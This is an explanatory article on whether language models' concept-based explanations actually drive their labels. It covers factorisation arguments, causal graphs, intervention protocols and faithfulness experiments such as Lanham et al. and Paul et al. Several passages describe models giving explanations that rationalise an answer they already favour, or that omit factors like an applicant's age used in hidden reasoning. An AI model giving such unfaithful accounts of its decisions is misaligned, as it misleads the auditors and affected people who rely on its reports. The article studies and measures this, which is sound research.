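# Concept explanations from large language models, and whether the answers depend on them

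## What a concept explanation is and how a language model produces one

A concept explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision by naming properties of the input that a person can understand. Older methods mostly highlight the words or pixels that had the greatest influence on the decision. *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) criticizes such methods for showing which parts of the input a model relies on but not what it detects in them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made concept explanations easy to get, because anyone can ask for one in the prompt.

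Suppose a patient writes in an online review that a medicine works but makes her drowsy. Someone asks a language model whether the medicine was effective, whether it had side effects, and whether the review is positive or negative overall. The model writes "effective: yes; side effects: yes" and labels the review "positive". It may have chosen the label by weighing the benefit against the drowsiness, as its answer suggests, or it may have reached the label some other way and written the two concepts only because the prompt asked for them.

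A concept is a property of the input that a person can understand. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) adds that many inputs should share the property and that it should be directly relevant to the task. "Has side effects" meets both conditions, but "mentions a Tuesday" is not directly relevant to the task. A stated concept is a concept together with the value the model writes for it. The task label is the model's final answer, such as "positive".

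The drowsiness example adapts one from De Santis, Bich and colleagues. In their version, the drawback counts for little because the reviewer says most other medications have the same side effect. A list of concepts leaves out that reason. "Effective: yes; side effects: yes" would be just as compatible with the label "negative", because the list doesn't show how the values combine.

### How the model writes its answer

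A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes all the text so far, called the context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the context for the next step. Researchers call this autoregressive generation. *CausalFlip* (2026), a paper on causal judgement in language models, gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens:

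$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. So when the model writes the label, its choice can depend on the instruction, the review and anything it has already written, but not on anything it writes afterwards.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) divides a response into a reasoning chain and an answer span, both generated from the same growing context. The drug review can be divided the same way, with the stated concepts in place of the reasoning chain. But the reader makes this division. The same mechanism generates "side effects: yes" and "positive", and no part of it treats the first as a premise and the second as a conclusion.

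Training does not ensure that the answer depends on the explanation either. *CausalFlip* points out that the training objective rewards the use of any regularity in the context that improves next-token prediction, including spurious correlations with the label. For example, if grateful patients tend to use exclamation marks, those marks can help the model predict "positive", whatever it writes about effectiveness.

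### Three ways of asking

In label-first order, the model writes the label "positive" and then the concepts, so the written concepts cannot have affected the label. They may still correctly describe what did affect it, just as a person can give the true reason for a decision after making it.

In concept-first order, the model writes "effective: yes; side effects: yes" and then, in the same response, the label. The label can then depend on the written concepts, but it doesn't have to, because the review is still in the context and the model can base the label directly on it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) calls this order "explain-then-predict" and the reverse "predict-then-explain". It reports that explaining first did not improve faithfulness, perhaps because the models did not need to reason in advance to do the tasks.

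The last procedure uses two calls. The first returns the concepts, and a program copies them into the prompt for the second, which returns the label. *CBVLM* (2025) applies this to medical images. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, judges whether each clinical concept is present in the image, and the query for the diagnosis then includes those judgements. *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* (2024) uses one model to predict the concepts of a skin lesion from the image and a second, a language model, to give the diagnosis from the predicted concepts.

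With two calls, the guarantee depends on whether the second prompt repeats the original input. If the prompt contains only "effective: yes; side effects: yes", the model has no other information about this patient. If it also contains the review, the model can again bypass the concepts, and using two calls guarantees no more than putting the concepts first in a single response.

A two-call procedure that withholds the review works like an older design, the concept bottleneck model. Such a model maps the input $x$ to a set of concept scores $g(x)$, then computes the label from those scores alone, $\hat{y}=f(g(x))$. Sinha and Zhang trace the design to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues, whose model graded knee X-rays from concepts such as the state of the joint space. The label depends on the concept scores by construction, but the scores can omit information needed to get the label right.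 In De Santis, Bich and colleagues' version of the drug review example, a bottleneck model classifies the review as negative because side effects usually go with bad reviews and the part that computes the label doesn't receive the remark excusing them.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that asking a model for an explanation may influence its decision. The label a model gives along with its concepts may therefore differ from the one it would have given without them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the label the model gives when it isn't asked for concepts.

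### Plausible and faithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues define plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it agrees with human reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's decision process. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a model classifies the drowsiness review as negative and its explanation is that it treats every side effect as disqualifying, that explanation may be perfectly faithful and still seem wrong-headed to the reader.

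Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, because researchers can ask people to judge it. De Santis, Bich and colleagues showed 46 participants pairs of explanations from two competing systems and had them choose the more plausible one or neither. But the result depends on who is judging. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flaw.

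*Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, shows how little a plausible explanation can prove. In its example, a reviewer praises a drug for helping them concentrate for longer than Adderall did, and recalls that Adderall caused dry mouth and aggressive behaviour. When the prompt included the rule that an effective drug without side effects earns a positive label, the model answered "positive" and cited the better concentration and the absence of the earlier side effects. When that rule was replaced with one saying that side effects earn a negative label, the model answered "negative" and cited the dry mouth and the aggression.

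Both explanations read well, but the second is mistaken, since the side effects belonged to the other drug. The example shows that a model can write a fluent concept-based justification for either label, so fluency is poor evidence of how the model reached the label it gave. This is only one review, chosen as an illustration, and the model was following instructions, so we can't conclude that explanations are inaccurate about how the model decided in ordinary use.

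Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Calling an explanation "faithful" without naming the test therefore conveys little.

### Three questions about one explanation

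Much confusion about concept explanations comes from running together three questions. Take the stated concept "effective: yes".

One can check whether a concept explanation is true of the input by reading the review, or by comparing the model's answers with human annotations over many reviews. De Santis, Bich and colleagues made this comparison for Mixtral 8x7B, now an old model. They scored it by macro-averaged F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and gives rare values the same weight as common ones. The model reached 83% on drug reviews, slightly above the best system the researchers had trained on human concept labels. On Italian comments about videos and advertisements, where the concepts were emotions such as trust and surprise, it reached 64%, against 77% for the best trained system.

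Whether a concept label is true also depends on how the prompt defines the concept. The prompt published by De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues sets effectiveness to 1 if the drug was "highly effective" and to 0 if it was marginally effective or not effective. A patient who found some relief would therefore get the label "effective: no", which is correct by that definition but would mislead anyone who hasn't read it.

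Models also don't always give the answers that their internal representations could support. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) made copies of an image of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and asked two vision-language models which of two copies was redder. The answers differed markedly from the true order, and some changed when the two images swapped places. Yet the researchers recovered the order perfectly when they took the internal image representations of the worse model, Moondream2, and matched them to a series of reference images sorted by redness. The representations therefore contained the information, which was probably lost before the model produced its written answer.

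To test whether the label depends on the written concept, one can leave the review alone, change "effective: yes" to "effective: no", and have the model write the label again. If the label changes from "positive" to "negative", it depends on the stated concept. The test doesn't apply when the model writes the label first, for the reason already given. The edit also has to be one that should change the label. Changing "side effects: yes" to "side effects: no" should leave a positive label positive even in a model that relies heavily on what it has written, so an unchanged label after that edit proves nothing.

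This kind of dependence is weaker than what Barbiero and colleagues require of an interpretable model, which is that fixing the concepts should fix the output. A model may change its label when the written concept changes and still respond to the tone of the review.

To test whether the concept in the input influenced the label, one rewrites the review so that the medicine does not work, keeps everything else as close as possible to the original, and runs the whole procedure again from the start. If the label changes, the medicine's effectiveness influenced it, whether or not the written concepts also change.

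The answers can differ even when the outputs are identical. Each model in the table writes "effective: yes; side effects: yes" and then "positive" for the drowsiness review.

| How the model arrives at "positive" | Is "effective: yes" true of the review? | Does the label change if the written concept changes? | Does the label change if the review says the medicine failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes effectiveness from the review and ignores its own written line | Yes | No | Yes |
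| It writes "effective: yes" for every drug review and then follows that line | Yes | Yes | No |
| It responds only to the friendly tone of the review | Yes | No | No |

In the top row, the stated concept affected the model's answer, but the written line did not. In the middle row, the answer does depend on the written line, but the model would write the same line about a useless drug. Checking the stated concepts against this one review reveals no problem with any of the three models.

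We cannot tell from a single changed label whether there is dependence or influence. Identical inputs can produce different outputs across runs, and Herrewijnen and colleagues add that removing a comma can be enough to alter a prediction. They conclude that existing tests, which mostly alter the input, do not suit a language model's explanations of itself. That seems too strong, because repeated runs and control edits that change the wording but not the concept do much to separate the concept's effect from the effects of incidental wording and random variation. Tests without these controls are still open to their objection.

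### Who uses concept explanations, and what they need from them

In review analysis, which De Santis, Bich and colleagues study, the concepts are often of interest in themselves. A drug maker who wants to know how many patients report side effects needs the stated concepts to be accurate, but need not care whether the label "positive" depended on them.

In medical image classification, the diagnosis also needs to depend on the concepts. *CBVLM* puts the detected clinical concepts into the diagnostic query to ground the diagnosis in them. A doctor who corrects a wrong concept will expect the diagnosis to reflect the correction. If the model derives the diagnosis from the image without using the concepts, the correction has no effect, and the doctor may mistake the unchanged diagnosis for confirmation.

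Influence matters most to people who audit or contest decisions, a group that Herrewijnen and colleagues say includes developers, regulators and the people affected. For example, a model screening job candidates might output "relevant experience: yes; required degree: no" and reject the applicant. Both answers may be correct, and the rejection may even depend on them. But if the same application with a later date of birth would have passed, then age influenced the decision and the explanation left it out.

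## Theory: why stating concepts first does not make the label depend on them

Stating the concepts before the label allows the label to depend on them but does not ensure that it does. A one-line probability argument shows exactly what the order guarantees.

### What the order guarantees

Call the instruction and the review together $x$, the written concepts $c$ and the label $y$. The token-by-token formula for a whole text then groups into two factors:

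$$p(c,y\mid x)=p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes these concepts for this review. The second is the probability of the label once the concepts are in the context. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the same two factors for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

The review appears in the second factor as well as the first, so the label can come straight from it. In the extreme case

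$$p(y\mid x,c)=p(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every } c,$$

and the label has the same probability whatever the concept lines contain. The model then gives two separate answers about one review and happens to print the concepts first. This is consistent with the factorisation, which is only the chain rule of probability and holds for any two random quantities. At the opposite extreme, $p(y\mid x,c)=p(y\mid c)$, and the review affects the label only by affecting the concepts.

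Training does not necessarily favour a model that takes the label only from the concept lines over one that takes it only from the review. If the concept lines in the training texts always match the review and contain enough information to determine the label, both models will predict the training labels equally well. Their predictions would differ only on texts where a concept line contradicts the review, and the training data contain no such texts.

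### The causal graphs

A causal graph represents these cases with arrows. An arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first while holding everything else fixed would change the second.

In a chain, $x\to c\to y$, the review affects the label only through the concepts. Concept bottleneck models have this structure. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, attached a layer with one neuron per concept to a pretrained language model, then trained a linear layer to classify the text from those neurons alone. Concept $j$ adds $W_{ij}A_j(x)$ to the score of class $i$, where $A_j(x)$ is the neuron's activation, with negative values set to zero, and $W_{ij}$ is a learned weight. Anyone who changes the activation can calculate what happens to the score. (Whether the activation carries only the concept in its name is a separate problem, called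 leakage.)

In a fork, $c\leftarrow x\to y$, the concepts and the label both come from the review and neither affects the other. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) discuss a network of this kind, which outputs concepts and label separately from the same input, and note that changing its predicted concepts "will not affect the model's prediction of y". In their experiments, a network trained to name a bird's species along with attributes such as wing colour got 16.2% of species wrong, against 17.5% for a standard network trained on species alone. Learning the concepts apparently helped the network predict species, which could mislead a reader into thinking that its prediction depended on the concepts it output, but correcting one of those concepts would not have changed the predicted species.

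Unlike that network, a language model writes the concepts before it computes the label, so an arrow from $c$ to $y$ is possible. If the model uses both routes, the graph contains $x\to c$, $c\to y$ and $x\to y$. Koh and colleagues call the direct arrow from input to label a side channel, and point out that it prevents anyone from intervening on one concept in isolation. If a radiologist changes "bone spur: yes" to "bone spur: no", whatever looked like a bone spur is still in the X-ray, and the model can still use it to compute the label.

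Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the closest published statement of this worry about language models in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, though they discuss reasoning rather than concepts. They observe that an autoregressive model lets each token depend on all the tokens before it, but that on a particular task it "could potentially work in any subgraph" of this fully connected graph. They call the fork a "common cause" structure. They argue that a model that works this way is explaining an answer it already favours rather than reasoning towards one, and that a reader can hardly tell this from the response unless the reasoning and the answer openly conflict. In a follow-up, *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) conclude that a language model's behaviour is "most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining".

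The top variable in both papers' graphs is the instruction, meaning the task description and the wording of the question, while the question itself stays constant. An answer that changes with the written reasoning but not with a reworded or biased instruction therefore counts as a causal chain, even if it also depends directly on the question. The review in the drug example corresponds to the question, so a model that meets this definition of a causal chain could still base its label partly on the review directly, bypassing the concepts it stated.

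Other published statements are broader. De Santis and colleagues write that the explanations language models give of themselves "often do not reflect the actual decision-making process", and cite earlier studies for this rather than arguing from how the models generate text. *CausalFlip* does argue from generation. It calls chain of thought "essentially correlational instead of causal" because the model draws each step from a probability distribution conditioned on the question and the steps before it. This treats two senses of "causal" as one. The written steps can cause the answer, in the sense that different steps would have led to a different answer. The argument instead supports the claim that the steps may not follow the real causes in the problem.

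Koh and colleagues use an example from their knee X-rays to distinguish a model's dependence on a concept from the concept's causal role in the disease. Suppose that swelling accompanies severe arthritis but does not cause it. A bottleneck model can still predict severity from swelling. Its label then depends on swelling, and editing the swelling score will change the prediction. The rest of this section concerns only dependence inside the model.

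### Two models with the same output

Suppose two language models, A and B, both write "effective: yes; side effects: yes" for the drowsiness review and then label it "positive". The table shows invented probabilities of "positive" after the original concept line and after someone changes "effective" to "no" without changing the review.

| | Probability of "positive" after "effective: yes" | Probability of "positive" after "effective: no" | Change |
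|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

Model A is close to the fork, in which the input affects the concepts and the label separately, while Model B relies heavily on the concept line to choose its label. Both models give the same original response and assign the label the same probability, so studying that response alone cannot distinguish them.

Running the models again may not help either. Under deterministic decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so both models print the same text every time. Neither model ever writes "effective: no" about this review, so the second column of probabilities never affects the output. With random sampling, the models would sometimes write it. If each did so in one run out of twenty, 2,000 runs of each model would produce about 100 such responses. Model A would label about 90 of its 100 "positive",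 and model B about 15.

Deterministic settings are common in this research. De Santis and colleagues used one when their language model annotated concepts. Bao and colleagues used one in all their experiments, but they also edited the reasoning, so they did not need sampling to vary it. Deterministic decoding can still hide the effect of an edit. If the edit lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.55, the printed label would stay the same. It is better to compare the label's probability before and after the edit, or its frequency over many samples.

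One might hope to learn more from many reviews. If the label is "positive" nearly every time the model writes "effective: yes", surely the two are connected? They are, but the review may be the whole connection. Take 1,000 reviews, half by patients whose drug worked and half by patients whose drug did not, and suppose that the first half should get positive labels and the second half negative ones. Let a fork-shaped model get the concept right 95% of the time and the label right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The concept and the label match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

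$$0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905.$$

So they match in about 905 reviews out of 1,000, although changing the concept would never change the label.

Even a mistake shared by the concept and the label doesn't show that the label depends on the concept. A sarcastic patient might write that the drug "worked wonders, if you enjoy lying awake". The model may take this literally when it writes the concept and again when it writes the label, so that both are wrong in the same direction without either having led to the other.

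### What an edit to the text measures

Changing a written concept while leaving the review alone is an intervention. In most sciences, showing that an intervention isolates one cause takes careful argument, but a short argument is enough for a language model whose whole transcript is visible.

The model computes the probabilities of the label from the text that comes before it, and from nothing else. Write this computation as $F(x,c)$. In the original run the label comes from $F(x,c)$, and in the edited run from $F(x,c')$, where $c'$ is the edited concept line. The model may well have formed some internal leaning towards "positive" while it processed the review, but $x$ determines that leaning, and $x$ is the same in both runs. Nor does the random draw that picked the original concept words leave any trace except the words themselves. So the edit is the only difference, and

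$$p(y\mid x,\mathrm{do}(c=c'))=p(y\mid x,c=c').$$

Here "do" marks a value the experimenter sets rather than one the model produces. In general the two sides can differ because some unseen factor may influence both $c$ and $y$, but there is no such factor when the full text is in view. This is also why the 2,000 sampled runs above would have worked, since the sampler's random choices act as a randomised experiment on the concept line.

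The software must recompute the label from the edited text without reusing internal values stored while processing the original concept line. If the computation varies from run to run, estimating $F$ also takes repeated runs.

With several concepts there is a further choice to make. After changing "effective" to "no", one can keep "side effects: yes" as it stands, or delete it and let the model write it again. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) takes the second course for reasoning steps: it replaces one step and has the model regenerate everything after it. For two concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$, the probability of the label is then

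$$p(y\mid x,\mathrm{do}(c_1=c_1'))=\sum_{c_2}p(c_2\mid x,c_1')\,p(y\mid x,c_1',c_2).$$

The first concept's total effect on the label includes any effect it has through the second concept, which is left out if the second concept is kept fixed. Suppose the model writes a line "worth taking: yes" between the concepts and the label. If that line is kept when effectiveness is changed, the label may stay "positive" and effectiveness may look irrelevant, even though it determined what the line contained.

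The measurement is exact for the text that the experimenter wrote, but we can't conclude much more from it. "Effective: no" clearly contradicts a review that praises the drug. A model might rely on the review when the two conflict, but still follow its own concept line when the review is ambiguous. Model A's drop of 0.02 therefore doesn't show that the model never uses what it has written.

### Hidden reasoning

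Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before their response, and some providers hide it from users. When the reasoning is hidden, the argument above fails because the label no longer depends only on text the user can see. Fu and colleagues treat this "thinking" as a separate variable, $t$, which comes before the concepts and can affect both the concepts and the label. The model samples $t$, so the review does not determine it.

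Suppose that in 90% of runs on the drowsiness review, the model concludes in its hidden reasoning that the patient is satisfied, then writes "effective: yes" and "positive". In the other 10%, it concludes that she is dissatisfied and writes "effective: no" and "negative". Suppose also that the label depends only on the hidden conclusion. Someone who collects many responses to this review will see "positive" after every "yes" and "negative" after every "no", so the label will appear to depend entirely on the concept line. But if they could change the concept line without changing the hidden reasoning, the label would still be "positive" in 90% of runs, whichever value the line contained.

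The formulas show where the two part ways:

$$p(y\mid x,c)=\sum_t p(t\mid x,c)\,p(y\mid x,t,c)$$

$$p(y\mid x,\mathrm{do}(c))=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t,c)$$

When the model writes "effective: no" in its response, that is evidence about what the hidden passage concluded, so the first sum weights the passages accordingly. The same words are not evidence about the passage if we insert them ourselves.

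A researcher who can see $t$ and keep it fixed recovers the exact measurement, because $t$ then counts as part of the preceding text. Fu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, whose thinking can be inspected. They replaced parts of either the thinking or the visible reasoning with random content and kept the other fixed. An outsider who cannot see the thinking usually has to put the edited concept into a new prompt. The model then produces new hidden reasoning, which may use the edited concept or contradict it. This test measures how the whole system responds to a supplied concept, which can be useful, but it does not show whether the label in the original response depended on the concept written there.

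In what Fu and colleagues call an ideal causal chain, the thinking can also affect the answer directly. This is reasonable if the question is whether the model reasons its way to an answer. It is inadequate for a person who sees only the concepts, because an applicant's age could count against her in the hidden thinking without being listed among the concepts.

### When the label comes first

In label-first order the factorisation runs the other way:

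$$p(y,c\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$$

The factor for the label contains no concepts, so editing the concepts cannot change the label, but they may still correctly describe what caused it. Suppose a model labels a review "positive" exactly when the patient reports that the drug worked, then writes "effective: yes" after each positive label and "effective: no" after each negative one. Its explanation is always correct, although it never affects the label.

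Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model can give such a report. Following an earlier argument by Sarkar, they hold that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, "without access to meta-information about the prediction process itself". That seems too strong as a claim about what is possible. In a transformer, the usual architecture for these models, the computation of each new token can draw on internal values from earlier positions, including values that went into the label. The architecture does not guarantee that training has taught a model to turn those values into an accurate report, so whether it has is an empirical question.

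Asking for the label first has one advantage. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation requires keeping the decision separate from the writing of the explanation. If the label is requested in one call that doesn't mention concepts, and the concepts in a later call, the explanation cannot influence the decision, so the label is the one the model would have given anyway.

### Does missing dependence make an explanation unreliable?

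Whether the label needs to depend on the stated concepts is determined by what the explanation is for. Someone who corrects a concept in order to correct the label needs the label to depend on that concept. With model A above, such a correction changes the probability of "positive" by only 0.02, so the label stays the same. Koh and colleagues point out that for such corrections to work, the model's concepts must also match the real ones. If its "bone spur" score follows something else in the image, setting the score to the true value may not improve the grade.

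*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* suggests that corrections to written concepts can affect the label when a dedicated classifier works from the text. In its system, LangCBM, a vision-language model describes the visual concepts in words, and a separate, lightweight pipeline extracts the concepts and classifies the image. The paper reports high label accuracy after people correct the concepts. This result doesn't show whether a language model would use the same corrections when it writes the label itself and still has access to the original input.

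*Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers a measure for detecting influences that a model's explanations leave out. It compares the effect of each input concept on the model's answer with how often the explanations mention that concept. An auditor would look for concepts with a large effect and few mentions. The definition assumes that one can change each concept without changing the others, which is hard to do in a job application, where age and years of experience are correlated.

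Dependence on the stated concepts does not protect an auditor from being misled. Suppose that a hiring model writes either "relevant experience: yes" or "relevant experience: no" and accepts exactly the candidates marked "yes". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it writes "yes" for 90% of applications from younger candidates and for 60% of otherwise identical applications from older ones. The acceptance rates then differ purely because of age, even though every decision depends completely on the stated concept. The age effect lies in the first factor, $p(c\mid x)$, which editing the concept line does not test. A label-first explanation that named age would be much more useful to an auditor, even though the label could not depend on it.

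An auditor also can't find the missing concept by reading the explanation more carefully. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) therefore has a language model propose concepts that might influence decisions without appearing in the stated reasons, preferably ones that can be phrased as yes-or-no questions so that later steps can use them to classify inputs. Researchers can also supply the list themselves.

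A third use of explanations is to predict what the model will do with similar inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer make such predictions. The proposed test compares the observer's predictions with and without the explanation, so an explanation can pass even if the label does not depend on the written words. The paper likens self-explanations to LIME and SHAP, two methods that fit a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour near a given input. The simple model can describe the original decision well even though it plays no part in making it.

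An explanation can therefore be reliable for predicting the label even if the label does not depend on the stated concepts. But it may predict well only because the stated concepts usually occur together with whatever the model is responding to. If a model responds to a friendly tone and writes "effective: yes" whenever a review has one, an observer who trusts the explanation will predict well as long as satisfied patients sound friendly. The prediction will fail on a furious review of a drug that worked.

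## Experiments that change the stated concepts before the label is written

To test whether a label depends on the written concepts, researchers change a written concept, leave the input alone, and let the model write the label. Predicting the labels accurately from the concepts doesn't show this dependence, because an observer can predict a model's labels well from concepts the model never used.

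### The protocol

The experiment needs a model that will continue a response somebody else has partly written. For the drug review it runs as follows.

1. Give the model the instruction and the review, then store the concepts, the label and the label's probability.
2. Change one concept, say "effective: yes" to "effective: no", and note in advance which label the change should favour.
3. Put the edited concepts where the originals stood, after the same instruction and the same review, and end the text just before the label.
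4. Let the model write the label, and record the probability of the original label again.
5. Do the same for many reviews, one concept at a time.

Call the original concepts for review $i$ $c_i$, the edited ones $c_i'$, and the labels that follow them $y_i$ and $y_i'$. Over $N$ reviews, the rate of changed labels is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i'\neq y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a changed label and 0 otherwise. The average loss of probability is

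$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p(y_i\mid x_i,c_i)-p(y_i\mid x_i,c_i')\big).$$

The rate is easier to explain to a user, but the probability also shows shifts too small to change the printed label. Both numbers will look low if they include edits that shouldn't change the label, so the experimenter notes the expected label in step 2.

After editing a line, the experimenter can keep the lines that follow, which isolates the edited line's own effect, or have the model rewrite them, which adds any effect that runs through them. But rewriting lets the model undo the edit, for instance by writing "worth taking: yes" about a drug now listed as ineffective. The new lines may also differ from the old ones by chance, so a fair baseline is the labels the model gives after rewriting the same lines below an unedited "effective: yes".

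### Controls

A changed label is good evidence of dependence only if edits that shouldn't matter don't change the label. The simplest check is to reinsert the value the model already gave, such as "effective: yes", using the same method as the real edit. Any change in the label must then come from the procedure itself: random sampling, a stray space, or a new position if the concepts were moved to a different prompt.

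A paraphrase changes a concept's wording but keeps its value, for example by replacing "effective: yes" with "the drug worked: yes". If paraphrasing changes as many labels as switching the value to "effective: no" does, the model is responding to wording.

Changing an irrelevant concept, such as "names the pharmacy: yes", shows whether the model reacts to any altered value. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) scores relevant and irrelevant edits separately. Its concepts are action units, which are coded facial movements, but the same scoring would suit written concepts. Counterfactual sensitivity is the share of edits to relevant units that move the target label's score in the expected direction. Counterfactual invariance is the share of edits to irrelevant units that leave the score within a set tolerance. A model that ignores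 its concepts has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, so neither number means much alone. Sensitivity also counts movements of any size, so a model whose scores changed at random would have a sensitivity of about half.

The scheme requires knowing which concepts are relevant. For one of the paper's datasets, of faces in pain, these are known by definition, because the standard pain score combines six specified action units. Most tasks have no such definition. An applicant's age should be irrelevant to a hiring decision, but if changing "over 50: yes" to "no" changes the label, the experimenter has found a bias and should not dismiss it as a failed control.

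In a hypothetical set of 100 positive reviews, changing effectiveness to "no" turns 40 labels negative. If restating the value changes 2 labels, a paraphrase changes 5 and an irrelevant edit changes 8, most of the 40 changes come from what the effectiveness line says. If the irrelevant edit changes 35, the experiment mainly shows that editing any line can change the model's labels.

### Early experiments on written reasoning

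The early experiments edited chain of thought, which is looser than a list of concepts. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, four sentences long on average, and altered them in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
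- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then had the original model write the rest again.
- They had a model reword the opening sentences without seeing the question, then had the original model continue.
- They replaced all the reasoning with strings of dots.

One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly reached 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In this case the answer depended on the written figure.

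Lanham and colleagues summarised the cuts by plotting how often the model kept its original answer as it saw more of its reasoning, then measuring the area above the curve. An area of zero would mean the answer never changed, wherever they cut. The area was 0.44 for algebra problems, 0.26 for logic questions and 0.02 for easy school science. With inserted mistakes, the figures were 0.52, 0.31 and 0.07. Some of that increase may be chance, since the model wrote new reasoning after each mistake, and new reasoning can change the answer even without a mistake. Having the model rewrite its reasoning from the same point without a mistake would show how much.

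The differences between tasks are too large for chance to explain. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its reasoning when it can't do the task otherwise. The model got 96% of the easy science questions right with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its accuracy on algebra from 28% to 43%. In line with this, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. But reasoning can affect answers without improving them. On the logic questions, accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%, although these answers were the second most sensitive to cuts in the reasoning.

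The other two edits tested whether something besides the content of the reasoning was helping. Dots did not improve accuracy, so extra room for computation did not explain the benefit. Rewording left accuracy almost unchanged on most tasks, which suggests that the exact wording mattered little. But accuracy would also stay the same if a paraphrase made some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right, so a control for concept edits should count changed labels case by case.

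A list of concepts is more like a set of short questions and answers than like free reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) adapted the tests that cut reasoning short or add mistakes to it, and applied them to reasoning that a model had split into subquestions. Corrupting this reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting ordinary chain of thought. This gives some reason to hope that concept lists influence the label more than free text does, though the subquestions were steps towards an answer and not properties of an input.

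### Separating the two routes

Cutting the written text or inserting mistakes into it tests whether the answer depends on it. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) also measured how much the answer depends on the input when the text stays the same. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate variable.

Each question $X_0$ had an altered version $X_1$. "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became a question about Neptune, for example, which changes the right answer. GPT-4 wrote the altered questions and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. With reasoning $R_0$ for the original and $R_1$ for the altered version, they could mix the pieces. $Y_{01}$ is the answer to the original question after the reasoning about Neptune, and $Y_{10}$ the answer to the Neptune question after the original reasoning.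 The effects are differences in accuracy from the unmixed case $Y_{00}$:

$$\text{indirect effect}=\text{Acc}(Y_{00})-\text{Acc}(Y_{01}),\qquad \text{direct effect}=\text{Acc}(Y_{00})-\text{Acc}(Y_{10}).$$

For drug reviews, pairing a favourable review with the concepts from an unfavourable one would give the indirect effect, and pairing an unfavourable review with the concepts from a favourable one would give the direct effect.

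On grade-school maths problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 percentage points and a direct effect of 1.0, so its answers followed the written reasoning almost entirely. GPT-4's figures were 21.0 and 30.0. On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, such as the one about Poseidon, GPT-4 had a larger indirect effect than ChatGPT, 40.0 against 15.3, so neither model was more faithful on both kinds of question.

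When an effect is measured as a drop in accuracy, it cannot be larger than the original accuracy. Paul and colleagues attribute the small effects on a causal-understanding task to near-random performance. The same limit may partly explain why the indirect effect for Llama-3-70B fell from 66.9 on maths problems with two reasoning steps to 0 on problems with seven. They take this fall as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful, but longer problems are usually also harder, so the model may have had less accuracy to lose. Counting changed answers instead would avoid this problem.

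### Later tests, and tests of the tests

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) proposes judging faithfulness measures by their causal diagnosticity, which is how often a measure gives a faithful explanation a better score than an unfaithful one. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. A good measure should give a better score to an explanation that mentions singing than to one that mentions the number of albums she has sold. Because a model's real reason is hard to know, Zaman and Srivastava use models whose stored knowledge they have edited.

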